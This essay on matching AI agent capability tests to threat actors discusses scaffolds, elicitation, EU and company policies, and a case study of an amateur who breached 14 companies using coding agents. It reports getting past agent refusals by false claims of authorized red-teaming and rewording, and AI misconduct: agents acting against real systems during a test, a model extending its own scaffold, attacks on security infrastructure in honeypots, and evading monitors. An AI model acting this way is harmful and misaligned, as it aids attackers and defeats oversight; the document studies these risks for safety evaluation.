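# Matching AI agent tests to whoever controls the agent's scaffold

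## What an agent test configuration is, and who can change it

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and acts through tools, such as a command line or a browser. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and look for security flaws, and an attacker can use the same abilities. Developers and government institutes therefore test agents before and after release to estimate how much harm someone could do with one. The estimates are hard to interpret because an agent also includes the software, tools and permissions around the model, and a change to any of them can change the result.

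Test designers have to decide which version of the agent to build. A hobbyist with a subscription, a criminal programmer and an intelligence service may all use the same model, but they will build different software around it and spend very different amounts on running it. One approach is to match the test to whoever would control that software. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has adopted this approach in part.

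### What the model does and what the scaffold does

A scaffold, also called a harness, is the software around the model. It sends the model prompts, runs its tool calls, stores its memory and, if there are several copies of the model, coordinates them.

Suppose a traveller asks an agent to book the cheapest flight from Manchester to Lisbon next Friday that lands before noon. The scaffold assembles a prompt from the request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, such as a flight search and a booking form. It sends the prompt to the model, which returns text requesting a flight search with the airports and date filled in. The model cannot run the search itself, so the scaffold picks the request out of the model's output, runs the search and puts the results into a new prompt. The model then outputs a request to book the 7:40 departure. If it has left a field blank, the scaffold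 may return the error, try again or give up, depending on how its programmer wrote it. The loop ends when the model outputs a final answer or the scaffold reaches a limit on steps or cost.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) expresses this division of labor in symbols. At step t the agent has a state sₜ, which holds everything so far. The scaffold turns that state into the model's input text, c(sₜ). The model produces an action aₜ from a probability distribution that depends only on that text, aₜ ~ π(· | c(sₜ)). The environment returns an observation, and the scaffold combines state, action and observation into the next state, sₜ₊₁. The model never has direct access to sₜ, so if the scaffold shortens a long history and drops the line about landing before noon, the model cannot recover it.

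*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from Claude's developer Anthropic, uses a flight booking to explain what a test should grade. The agent may say it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The article also describes evaluating an agent as evaluating the scaffold and the model together.

### The six settings

A test configuration has six settings: the model version and its safeguards, the scaffold, the tools and permissions, the compute and number of attempts, the human help, and the target environment. The safeguards are refusal training, account monitoring, account bans, and classifiers that block dangerous requests.

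A recent test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) shows how much these settings cover. AISI ran three OpenAI models against a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising attacks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models took over the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI tested all three with their cyber safeguards off and without human help, and it warns that the results do not reflect public deployment.

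Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives many of the remaining details. The models started on a machine with standard security-testing software and a network connection, but no passwords. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and cost $168. The target had automated protection on its machines but no security team watching, no cloud services and no real users. A configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI noted that better scaffolding, a bigger budget or a person steering the agent could have improved the results.

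It is hard to say which attackers this configuration represents. An ordinary account doesn't give access to the model without its safeguards, but almost anyone could afford $168. The result is a strong measure of what the models can do unaided against an unmonitored network, but it would need adjusting up for some settings and down for others to forecast what a particular attacker would achieve.

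Making one setting realistic can also be dangerous. In an earlier cyber evaluation, AISI gave agents internet access to mirror an attacker's tools, and in a small number of runs the agents used it to act against real systems. AISI has since tightened that access, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Tighter limits protect outsiders, but they can leave the test agent with fewer tools than a real attacker's agent would have.

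### How far compute and the scaffold move a result

Compute has the clearer effect. AISI's *More compute, more capability* varied the number of tokens an agent could use and estimated its time horizon, which is the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need. For the best models on narrow cyber tasks, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the limit was 10 million tokens or more. If a test stops while scores are still rising with more tokens, its result is a lower bound on what the agent can do. The gains are largest where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. On a medical benchmark, every model levelled off within its usual token limit.

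The same number of tokens can go into one long attempt or several short ones. Repeated attempts are usually measured by pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, so an agent with a pass@1 of 5% has a pass@50 of about 92%. This measure suits an attacker who can fail unnoticed and try again, because the attacker needs only one success. An airline needs an agent that books correctly every time, and for that purpose Anthropic recommends measuring the probability that all k attempts succeed, pᵏ. With a 75% success rate and three attempts, that probability is about 42%. More attempts do not always substitute for longer ones. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, found that parallel attempts helped least on tasks where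 the agent works in a persistent environment, such as a terminal. They also say that results at large budgets are informative about well-resourced actors, and results at small budgets about misuse by those with fewer resources.

Researchers disagree about how much the scaffold matters. Zhang and colleagues argue that the scaffold often matters more than the choice of model on long tasks, among models of comparable strength. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of real software-repair tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% with a standardized scaffold and 55.4% with Anthropic's own scaffold, Claude Code, a difference of 9.5 points. Six leading models differed by only 4.9 points with the standardized scaffold.

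Two other studies suggest that the scaffold matters less. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a revised version of that benchmark, researchers ran three open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download and change) through three scaffolds on 642 tasks. The task explained 32% of the variance in success, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found differences of 0 to 8 percentage points between scaffolds, and only the largest was statistically distinguishable from zero. Zhang and colleagues had said it would count against their view if an experiment varied models and scaffolds together and found more variation between models. The 642-task experiment comes close to that, but it tested only three models and three scaffolds, and the scaffolds were all general-purpose coding tools. None of this work compares a general-purpose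 scaffold with one that an expert built for a particular kind of attack.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, offer a way to make sense of the conflict. They measured how far two scaffolds agree on the ranking of models over the same tasks, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement, and got values from 0.15 to 0.85 depending on the benchmark. So the scaffold's importance is itself a property of the task. Adding tasks does not remove the problem. With unlimited tasks, the reliability of a model ranking can rise no higher than

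σ²(M) / [σ²(M) + σ²(MA)/n],

where σ²(M) is the variance due to lasting differences between models, σ²(MA) the variance due to particular models suiting particular scaffolds, and n the number of scaffolds in the test. Only more scaffolds shrink the second term in the denominator.

The choice of scaffold affects cost far more consistently than it affects success. In the 642-task experiment, Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with one scaffold and 2.6 million with another, and Vats and Golev found differences of up to 40 times. A wasteful scaffold also reduces the capability of an attacker on a fixed budget, who runs out of money at a lower point on the compute curve, while a state could pay for the extra tokens.

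### Five threat actors

A threat actor is a person, group, state or model that could use an agent harmfully, and a test should represent that use. Five threat actors differ in how much of the configuration they control.

An ordinary user works through a developer's product or its API (the interface other programs use to send requests to the model) and changes the prompts and a few options. A skilled misuser on an API writes a new scaffold but cannot change the model itself. Someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model, training it further on chosen examples, changes both the scaffold and the model. A state program can do all of this with more staff and money, and may also use weights (a model's parameters) stolen from a developer. A misaligned model, one that pursues goals its operators did not intend, starts inside a scaffold that other people built and extends it.

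| Setting | Ordinary user | Skilled misuser on an API | Open-weight fine-tuner | State program | Misaligned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model and safeguards | Picks from the developer's list; safeguards stay on | Same list; can try to evade safeguards, cannot remove them | Retrains the model and can train refusals away | Commercial or open models, possibly stolen weights | Cannot normally alter its own parameters |
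| Scaffold | Changes prompts and a few options | Replaces it | Replaces it | Replaces it and employs engineers to improve it | Extends the one it starts in |
| Tools and permissions | Grants what the product offers | Connects outside tools | Connects outside tools | Adds private tools | Has what operators granted, plus what it can write or reach |
| Compute and attempts | Up to the plan's limits | Up to account limits and own money | Up to the hardware it can buy or rent | Large budget | The budget of its run, unless it obtains more |
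| Human help | Own effort, often little expertise | Own expertise | Own expertise, including in training | Teams of specialists | Usually none |
| Target environment | Chooses the target, not its defenses | Chooses the target, not its defenses | Chooses the target, not its defenses | Chooses the target, not its defenses | Whatever it can reach from where it runs |

The columns are ordered from least to most control only up to the state program. A misaligned model may have less money and fewer tools than a hobbyist, but it is already inside the system and needs no account. An open-weight fine-tuner has full control of a model, but this may be less useful than partial control of a stronger one. An outsider who only plants text in a web page or elsewhere for someone else's agent to read poses a different problem, because they control neither the model nor the scaffold.

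In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares a harmful outcome to a gate and an actor's resources to a ladder. A state or an expert already has many of the rungs, a novice has few, and AI adds some of the missing ones. The same model can therefore bring one actor within reach of the gate and leave another far below it. Musheno wants test protocols specific to each kind of actor.

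The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, similarly advises companies to state what tools, skills and resources they assume attackers have. It also notes that company safety frameworks focus on low-skilled actors and generally set no thresholds for highly skilled, well-resourced ones, even though these actors may be able to do the most harm.

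### Standing in for the attacker

Evaluators can't use the real attackers in their tests, so someone or something has to stand in for them. Joshua Clymer works through what this requires in the essay *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from Redwood Research. Redwood studies how to use AI systems safely when nobody can fully trust them.

Clymer begins with capabilities, which are a model's skills, and distinguishes them from propensities, which are what it tends to do when nobody has asked for harm. Either can be alarming without the other. An obedient model with strong hacking skills may help a criminal, while a weak model may break its operators' rules but do little damage. Clymer concedes that the two are hard to separate and uses a working definition, in which a capability evaluation gives an upper bound on the model's score on some measure of risk in a particular deployment.

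The evaluator gets that number in four steps. They first pick a measure of risk, such as how many backdoors an agent inserts into a company's code each month. They then build a proxy task that resembles the dangerous one, draw out the model's best performance on it, and extrapolate from the proxy to the real risk.

Elicitation means drawing out that performance through prompts, scaffolds, tools, extra compute or fine-tuning. Evaluators often start from a helpful-only model, which its developer has trained to follow instructions without refusing. A maximal configuration turns safeguards off and uses the strongest available elicitation to find an upper bound on performance. Under-elicitation is the error of measuring less capability than the threat actor could get from the same model. It is easy to make because elicitation is, according to AISI, "part science, part craft", and methods that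 work on one model or task often transfer poorly to another.

Clymer's central idea is that the evaluator replaces the untrusted person or model with a bounding adversary, which is a test team or modified model at least as dangerous as the one it replaces. If the substitute is weaker, the evaluator learns very little about the real actor from the substitute's failure.

There are two kinds of substitution, depending on which threat the evaluator is worried about. Human-bounding elicitation sets an upper bound on what a human adversary could achieve by prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning the model. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, tries to get the dangerous result before a real attacker does. Generalization-bounding elicitation sets an upper bound on what the model itself might do if something in real deployment brings out dangerous behavior that the test did not. The stand-in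 is a model that evaluators have prompted or trained to behave as badly as the real one plausibly could. The first four actors in the table call for human-bounding elicitation, and the misaligned model calls for generalization-bounding elicitation.

For human adversaries, the assessment depends on whether the testers have more labor and skill than the adversaries. Clymer imagines a red team of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone-wolf terrorists. The team outnumbers all the likely terrorists combined, and each contractor is probably more skilled. When outside researchers publish a better scaffold or fine-tuning method, both the terrorists and the contractors can use it, so the team keeps its advantage. The argument requires an honest estimate of the adversaries' numbers and skill, but no theory of how the model works. A state program could easily have the advantage over a test team,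 because a state can hire more specialists and keep its methods secret.

No such head count is available for a model, so an evaluator has to argue that the test did not miss any of the model's abilities, whether because of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) or for more ordinary reasons. One ordinary reason Clymer gives is that a model's best strategy may not be one a human would use. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents called the scoring function about eight times as often as the human participants did, so training a model to imitate people might hide some of what it can do.

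Clymer also says that a developer probably cannot produce a bounding adversary for the entire machine-learning research community. This is partly because the community is so large, but mostly because it keeps finding better ways to train and scaffold the same model after the test. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) note in *The Elicitation Game* that people have drawn hidden capabilities out of models, sometimes long after release. Clymer proposes forecasting such improvements and repeating the tests as methods advance. Repeating the tests protects the public only while the model stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can respond to a bad result. Once the developer releases the weights openly, it can learn that the model has become more dangerous but cannot recall the copies.

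If a strong stand-in fails, weaker actors with the same model will probably fail too, but its success does not show that an ordinary user could do the same. A developer who treated every such success as a forecast would overstate the danger from most customers.

### The claim in premises

The argument that a realistic test configuration depends on who controls the scaffold has three premises and a conclusion, and evidence could count against each of them.

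1. A test result describes a model in a configuration, and the settings make a material difference. If attackers got much the same results whatever scaffold, tools and budget they used, there would be little to match.
2. Threat actors differ in which settings they can change, and control of the scaffold is a good guide to the rest. Cases of unskilled people with elaborate scaffolds, or of serious harm through an unmodified product, would weaken this.
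3. A test puts a ceiling on what an actor can do only if the stand-in has at least that actor's control, labor and skill. This is close to true by definition, and the practical doubt is whether a test team can reach that level and show that it has.
4. An evaluator should therefore ask first who controls the scaffold, and choose the other settings to fit. That would be poor advice if a different setting, such as the safeguards or the amount of human help, more often decided how much harm an actor could do.

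## What the EU code and company policies require

The European Union has adopted a version of this advice in Appendix 3.2 of the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The July 2025 chapter applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the EU's AI Act treats as a source of "systemic risk". CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes the code as a tool to help companies comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show compliance some other way. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's powers to request information, get access to models and recall them start on August 2, 2026.

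### Matching the attacker and matching the product

Appendix 3.2 begins by requiring signatories to use elicitation techniques that are at least state of the art, which the code's glossary defines as beyond best practice. The techniques must limit the risk of under-elicitation and the risk that the model deceives its testers, for example by sandbagging. The European Commission gives examples of what an evaluator can adjust: test-time computation, rate limits, scaffolding, tools, prompts and fine-tuning. The examples do not include human help or the target environment.

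More specifically, signatories must "at least" match the elicitation capabilities of the misuse actors in each risk scenario and the context in which they expect people to use the model, for instance with equivalent scaffolding or tool access. To work out that context, a company has to consider the products it is planning and any it knows of that run on similar models, unless it can rule out a similar use of the new one. For example, a developer that knows its last model was used in coding agents can't test the next one only as a chatbot.

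Attackers and customers often build different agents, so these demands can call for different tests. Suppose a company plans to sell a model inside a coding assistant, and the attacker it worries about is a criminal programmer with API access. The two configurations might look like this:

| Setting | Matched to the criminal programmer | Matched to the coding assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Model and safeguards | A helpful-only model, or the released one plus serious attempts to evade its safeguards | The released model with safeguards on |
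| Scaffold | One written for attacks | The assistant's own |
| Tools and permissions | Security-testing software, no approval prompts | An editor, a command line and the approval prompts customers see |
| Compute and attempts | As much as the programmer could pay for | A normal customer's limits |
| Human help | An experienced operator who redirects the agent | A user who sets a task and checks the result |
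| Target environment | A defended network | A company's code and test systems |

Testing the attacker's configuration estimates how much damage the programmer could do. Testing the product configuration can reveal harm that nobody requested, such as an agent deleting a customer's files to finish a job faster. Testing a helpful-only model in an attack scaffold would reveal little about such harm, because customers will never use that agent. If the company tested only the product, safeguards and approval prompts could hide skills that the programmer would find. One configuration can satisfy both demands when the most likely misuser is an ordinary customer with the standard product, because the attacker then uses the same agent as everyone else and differs only in what they ask it to do.

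The developer chooses which attackers to match. Elsewhere in the chapter, signatories promise to write "appropriate" risk scenarios, but they decide how many to write and in how much detail. The code's definition of cyber risk, which can guide them, covers both lower barriers for malicious actors and greater impact from their attacks. A beginner is the natural choice for testing the first, and a professional group for testing the second. The glossary describes outside groups that attack an organization as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and major attack infrastructure already in place. Appendix 3.2 has no such profile for misuse actors, though an evaluator could use this one.

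Signatories also promise to give their evaluators adequate resources. These should include the model version with the fewest safeguards, enough compute for long and repeated runs, and engineers who can check whether a bug or a refusal has lowered a score. The code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for testing for most risks and methods. Under Appendix 3.3, signatories also test their safeguards against attacks such as fine-tuning and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do what it should refuse).

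### What OpenAI and Anthropic promised in 2025

Under Section 3.1 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of the company's policy on severe risks, evaluators try to approximate everything the adversary in OpenAI's threat model could extract from a model. They use the most capable settings, the best available scaffolds and a version that almost never refuses, which OpenAI calls the high end of expected elicitation. OpenAI also says tests should depend on the access attackers will have, so evaluators should fine-tune a model if the company is going to release its weights. If OpenAI later allows new kinds of access to an old model, such as fine-tuning, it may need to test the model again.

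OpenAI treats any one-time result as a lower bound on the capabilities that may emerge in use, because scaffolds and elicitation techniques keep improving. In Clymer's account, however, an evaluator wants an upper bound. A low lower bound doesn't show that a model is safe, so the company needs a margin above it. OpenAI says it takes the uncertainty into account and reassesses when techniques change, but it gives no figure for the margin.

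Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, had the same purpose but assumed an attacker with fewer resources. To clear a model, researchers had to show that they couldn't get sufficiently useful results from it, given enough resources to extrapolate to "realistic attackers". Because Anthropic assumed that those attackers might jailbreak the model or steal its weights, it tested models without the training that makes them refuse harmful requests, and considered what scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting would add. A footnote limited the exercise to techniques available to a moderately resourced group without large amounts of custom infrastructure or confidential information, both of which a state program could have.

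Anthropic's researchers estimated how much elicitation might improve before the next round of testing, and six months of accumulated advances triggered a new comprehensive assessment. This approach is more concrete than OpenAI's promise to reassess as needed, although Anthropic admitted that its forecasts were informal.

Both elicitation clauses are about attackers. Neither calls for a test that reproduces the product customers will use, which is half of what EU signatories must do. But the companies did tie their thresholds to particular kinds of actors. OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology concerns help for novices with a basic technical background, while one route to its "Critical" threshold is helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. Anthropic had one weapons threshold for people with undergraduate-level training and another for moderately resourced state programs. To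 tell which of these thresholds a model has crossed, evaluators must decide how much expertise to put into the test.

### What has changed since

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. In version 3.4, effective in July, the company says it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. It asks developers for a strong argument that a model is safe and publishes its own evidence in periodic Risk Reports.

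In this version, the attackers a developer should consider get stronger as models become more capable. If a model could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, the developer should argue that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more dangerous. If a model could replace the scarce experts needed to develop novel weapons, the argument should cover a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs. Once AI can automate the work of top research teams, it should cover users backed by leading states, as well as the developer's own staff, up to the CEO. These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following them on its own. They cover what the developer should argue, but leave the scaffold and budget to whoever runs the tests.

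Deception gets more attention than it used to. One of the main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic acknowledges that those capabilities may be stronger, and that models may recognize tests more often, than it believes.

OpenAI now has two documents, the *Preparedness Framework* and the *Frontier Governance Framework*. The second, from May 2026, is its public summary for the EU code and for California's frontier AI law. It keeps the principle that a one-time elicitation is a lower bound, but its passages on analyzing and accepting risk leave out the detail about scaffolds, fine-tuning and attackers' access. The omission may not matter much, because signatories give the EU's AI Office their full frameworks, and OpenAI (2026) said at publication that the *Preparedness Framework* remained the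 foundation of its approach.

In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting that framework after one of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised a framework that better reflects the environments in which models operate. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described evaluating both models and safeguards at every stage, with a safety review before a model moves to the next. As of early December, the second version of the framework still appeared to be the latest.

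### How much companies disclose

Outsiders usually learn only part of the configuration. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared the disclosures of eight companies with Appendix 3.2. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, it recorded flexible token limits in cyber tests and some pass@5 results in tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These details are useful for understanding compute, but readers also need to know which attacker the budget represents.

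For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, its capability evaluations in each category and its reasons for deploying, with redactions where it thinks them necessary. The promise doesn't mention scaffolds, budgets or numbers of attempts. *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI's account of preparing its GPT-6 Astra model for release, shows why such details matter. It notes that the published cyber results reflect access through Daybreak Blue, a program for defensive security work, and not the default production configuration. Without that note, a reader could easily assume that an ordinary customer would get the same results.

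Companies also fall short of their own standards. In the October 2024 entry of its online policy history, Anthropic (2026) admits that some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as best-of-N (keeping the best of several answers) and prompting the model to reason step by step. Readers could not have found this problem from the policy itself. Anthropic thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low and said it would track such gaps.

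The European Commission's code requires evaluations to be reproducible. A company can show this by, for example, giving the AI Office its test code, environments and elicitation techniques. That would let the office check a configuration, but it wouldn't help customers or independent researchers, who may not get to see the same material.

### Would one maximal test be enough?

Matching tests to whoever controls the scaffold is expensive and may be unnecessary. An expert team running the most capable configuration can do anything a hobbyist or a criminal programmer could do with the same model, so a single test of that configuration seems to cover everyone.

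The argument has a simple mathematical form. Let s(c) be the model's score on some dangerous task in configuration c. Let A be the set of configurations an attacker could assemble, and M the set available to the test team. If everything in A is also in M, then

max s(c) over A ≤ max s(c) over M.

If all of an attacker's options (A) are among the team's options (M), and the maximum over M is below the danger threshold, then the maximum over A must be too.

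This shortcut works well when models are weak. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, weren't yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, so it didn't need to ask whether a novice or an expert would benefit more. The same reasoning can support the release of an open-weight model, and OpenAI tried to apply it by running fine-tuning tests before releasing gpt-oss. The EU code also allows the shortcut, since developers need not use state-of-the-art methods where a less advanced one conclusively rules the risk out.

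Even then, the inequality concerns the best configuration in M, while the team knows only the best one it has tried. An untried scaffold or a better prompt could put the true maximum above the threshold, which is why OpenAI calls its results lower bounds. A state program may also have options outside M.

A high maximal score creates a bigger problem. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could no longer rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold, the first model to do so. But a maximum over M above the threshold doesn't determine the score for any particular A. If the threshold is 50% on some test and the expert team reaches 85%, an ordinary user with the standard product might reach 80%, or 10%. A developer would want to know which before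 deciding who gets access.

OpenAI made a decision of that kind when it planned a broad release of Astra with strong safeguards and kept the model's most advanced cyber abilities for a small group of testers, with defenders to follow. The maximal result justified caution, but the company couldn't use it to decide who should get which abilities. Customers with and without access to those advanced abilities can all write their own scaffolds through the API, and the two groups differ in how many safeguards they face. An evaluator who asked only who controls the scaffold would have put them together.

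A test with safeguards off also doesn't measure how well the safeguards work. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and the older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. A capability score would not have shown that difference, and even the refusal rate has to be interpreted for a particular attacker. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 20 would have about an 83% chance of getting past a 91.5% refusal rate at least once. In practice attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI's classifiers and account monitoring should stop some of them, so the risk depends heavily on how persistent the attacker is and how easily they can open new accounts. Anthropic's 2025 policy addressed this with a separate test, in which a red team with realistic access and resources attacked the deployed system. Anthropic added that such a test might be impossible to pass once a company releases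 the weights, because fine-tuning probably removes safeguards easily.

The highest score an expert can obtain doesn't indicate propensity either. Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding and exploiting security flaws, but it showed less propensity to attack in OpenAI's honeypot test. The test let agents attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving their assigned task. Sol tried to in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. Both models ran without cyber safeguards, on tasks that told them to develop exploits, so these rates don't describe normal use.

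To test conditions closer to normal use, OpenAI ran a simulation on more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, its coding agent. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as Sol. When OpenAI instructed Astra to get past its internal monitors, the model sometimes succeeded. That result is evidence about capability, and OpenAI keeps it separate from the Codex result. A helpful-only model would be a poor substitute in the Codex simulation because the training that removes its refusals may have changed the behavior being measured. Even a faithful copy of the product is only a starting point if the agent can extend its own scaffold, as a model did in AISI's July 2026 incident.

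Finally, maximal tests stop distinguishing one model from the next. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of turning known flaws into working attacks, and OpenAI had to build a newer version, partly because it suspected that Astra's training data included the old material. AISI's hardest cyber range had a similar problem with the two Astra models. Harder tests can make it possible to rank models again, at least for a while, but they can't show that a model lacks dangerous capabilities, so a developer has to rely on evidence about safeguards, access and behavior.

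### The temptation to assume a weak attacker

Supporters of the maximal test reply, with good reason, that developers who match tests to attackers also choose the attackers, and that a weaker attacker means cheaper tests, lower scores and fewer safeguards. "Realistic" is vague enough that a company could plausibly justify leaving out state programs because they are rare, or assuming that a criminal has a small budget and a mediocre scaffold.

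Anthropic's rules against the theft of model weights show that a developer can change such a boundary itself. Version 2.2 of its policy changed a footnote so that the rules no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic notes that the earlier text had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The change took effect on May 14, 2025, about when the rules became binding, since Anthropic first activated the safeguards in question that month. The rules are a security standard rather than an elicitation clause, and Anthropic may have had good reasons for the change.

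In the same policy, Anthropic excluded state programs that specifically target the company, on the grounds that further testing should confirm that the model wouldn't meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. This is a better way to exclude someone because the tests could show that the exclusion is wrong.

Appendix 3.2 also offers some protection. It makes matching the relevant attackers a minimum and requires signatories to use state-of-the-art techniques to limit under-elicitation. A company that assumed a weak attacker and tested no further would fail the general standard. The sensible reading is that a developer runs a near-maximal test first and adds matched tests if the result is worrying. The appendix can't prevent a company from leaving a serious attacker out of its risk scenarios, in which case the company has no duty to match that attacker's resources. If companies followed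 the Frontier Model Forum's advice to state the assumed skills and resources, outsiders could at least object.

A developer can also measure its stand-in against real people. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty combined. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met the goal in October, after comparing an automated system with bounties on its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September. Anthropic hopes this approach will eventually keep it ahead of state-sponsored teams. Outperforming the bounty participants is good evidence about attackers like them, but a state team has no reason to enter the bounty and reveal how well it would do.

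## An ordinary user with a standard coding agent: the 2026 breach of 14 companies

It is sometimes right to assume a weak attacker. In June 2026 the malware research group OALABS published an analysis of how a man broke into at least 14 companies using two ordinary coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. He seems to have known little about hacking. Both agents can run commands on the machine where the user installs them.

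The evidence is unusually direct because the researchers could read what the attacker had typed instead of inferring it from the damage. According to OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, the attacker had taken over a server belonging to a friend of the research group and was running the agents on it to attack others. Before cleaning the machine, the friend copied the attacker's working directory, which held logs of more than 1,000 sessions, including his prompts, the agents' tool calls and the models' reasoning.

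### What he did and what the agents did

The attacker used Claude Code for nearly all of the hacking. SlashGear's *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts* describes one exchange in which he pasted in a list of addresses and wrote "recon this". Claude worked out which services were reachable, looked up published flaws in them, wrote code to exploit the flaws and collected data. It also drafted a report on each victim, with an estimate of what the stolen data was worth. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports the researchers' conclusion that he had to frame his prompts correctly but did not have to be an expert. BGR's *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* adds that another AI may have written some of the prompts.

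The attacker supplied the targets, a cover story, a good deal of persistence and stolen copies of the agent. His Claude installation had belonged to a software developer who used it for website design, until someone broke into the developer's server on February 2. Within two weeks, the whole server had been copied to one the attacker controlled. His directory contained other stolen installations, so he may never have paid for a subscription.

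He made basic mistakes. He ran the agents on a machine whose owner could find them, and he asked the same copy of Claude to edit a résumé with his full name on it. Later, while checking whether someone had broken into one of his own servers, he revealed his home internet address. The most valuable thing he found was a bitcoin wallet holding roughly $4 million, but the file with its keys was encrypted, so he couldn't access the money. Nothing in the logs confirms that he profited from any of the 14 companies.

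Security researchers disagree about how much an attacker's skill still matters. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) argues that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. Talos, the threat research group of the networking company Cisco, studied prompt logs left by a range of attackers and concluded that skill largely determines what they achieve. Experts built elaborate platforms for breaking into systems. One novice got a model to write software for flooding websites with traffic, but had trouble getting it to work and had to argue with the model over each repair.

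In the 14-company case, the agents made up for the attacker's lack of technical skill while he was breaking in, but his inexperience limited the harm he did once inside. A test that counts only successful break-ins would therefore make a beginner look as dangerous as a professional who knows how to extort a company.

### Where the safeguards intervened

Over the 1,000 sessions, Claude recorded nine policy violations and Codex one. The attacker presented his requests as part of an authorized red-team exercise. When an agent blocked a request, he usually reworded it less aggressively and emphasized the authorization more.

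Most of the blocks came late, when he asked how to make money from the stolen data. Both agents often recognized that a legitimate exercise would not involve this. He eventually got a list of options, including extortion and direct theft, and a report titled "Goldmine" that ranked his victims by likely ransom. According to BGR, Claude did hold to one refusal, when he asked for data from the accounts of an individual and their family. It would not accept that an authorized exercise targets particular people.

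The safeguards were less effective earlier on because criminals and paid testers do much the same technical work. OALABS also hit several policy blocks when it used Claude to build a tool for reading the logs. Stricter blocking would have slowed the investigators too, so an evaluator needs to measure how often a product refuses legitimate security work as well as how often it refuses an attacker.

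The case proves that a persistent beginner could get past the safeguards on these models, but not how often beginners do. Ten blocks in 1,000 sessions can't be read as a general failure rate, because an attacker whom the safeguards stopped on the first day would not have left behind a directory full of stolen data. Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts offers a much larger sample of attackers. The logs also come from the attacker's side, so they don't show what Anthropic's account monitoring noticed. The stolen installations probably made monitoring harder, because the developer's months of website work looked innocent and a ban would have removed only one of the attacker's several copies.

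### A configuration for this attacker

The logs are detailed enough to fill in most of a test configuration.

| Setting | In the breach | In a test |
|---|---|---|
| Model and safeguards | Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, with their normal safeguards | Any model a customer can choose, with refusals, classifiers, account monitoring and bans active |
| Scaffold | Claude Code and Codex, apparently unmodified | The same products with default settings |
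| Tools and permissions | A command line, files and an internet connection | Whatever the product offers by default |
| Compute and attempts | The limits of the stolen accounts | The limits of one subscription, or a few |
| Human help | Vague prompts, a false claim of authorization, repeated rewording | People without security training, who may lie and try again |
| Target environment | Companies with weaknesses exposed to the internet | Many ordinary networks of varying quality |

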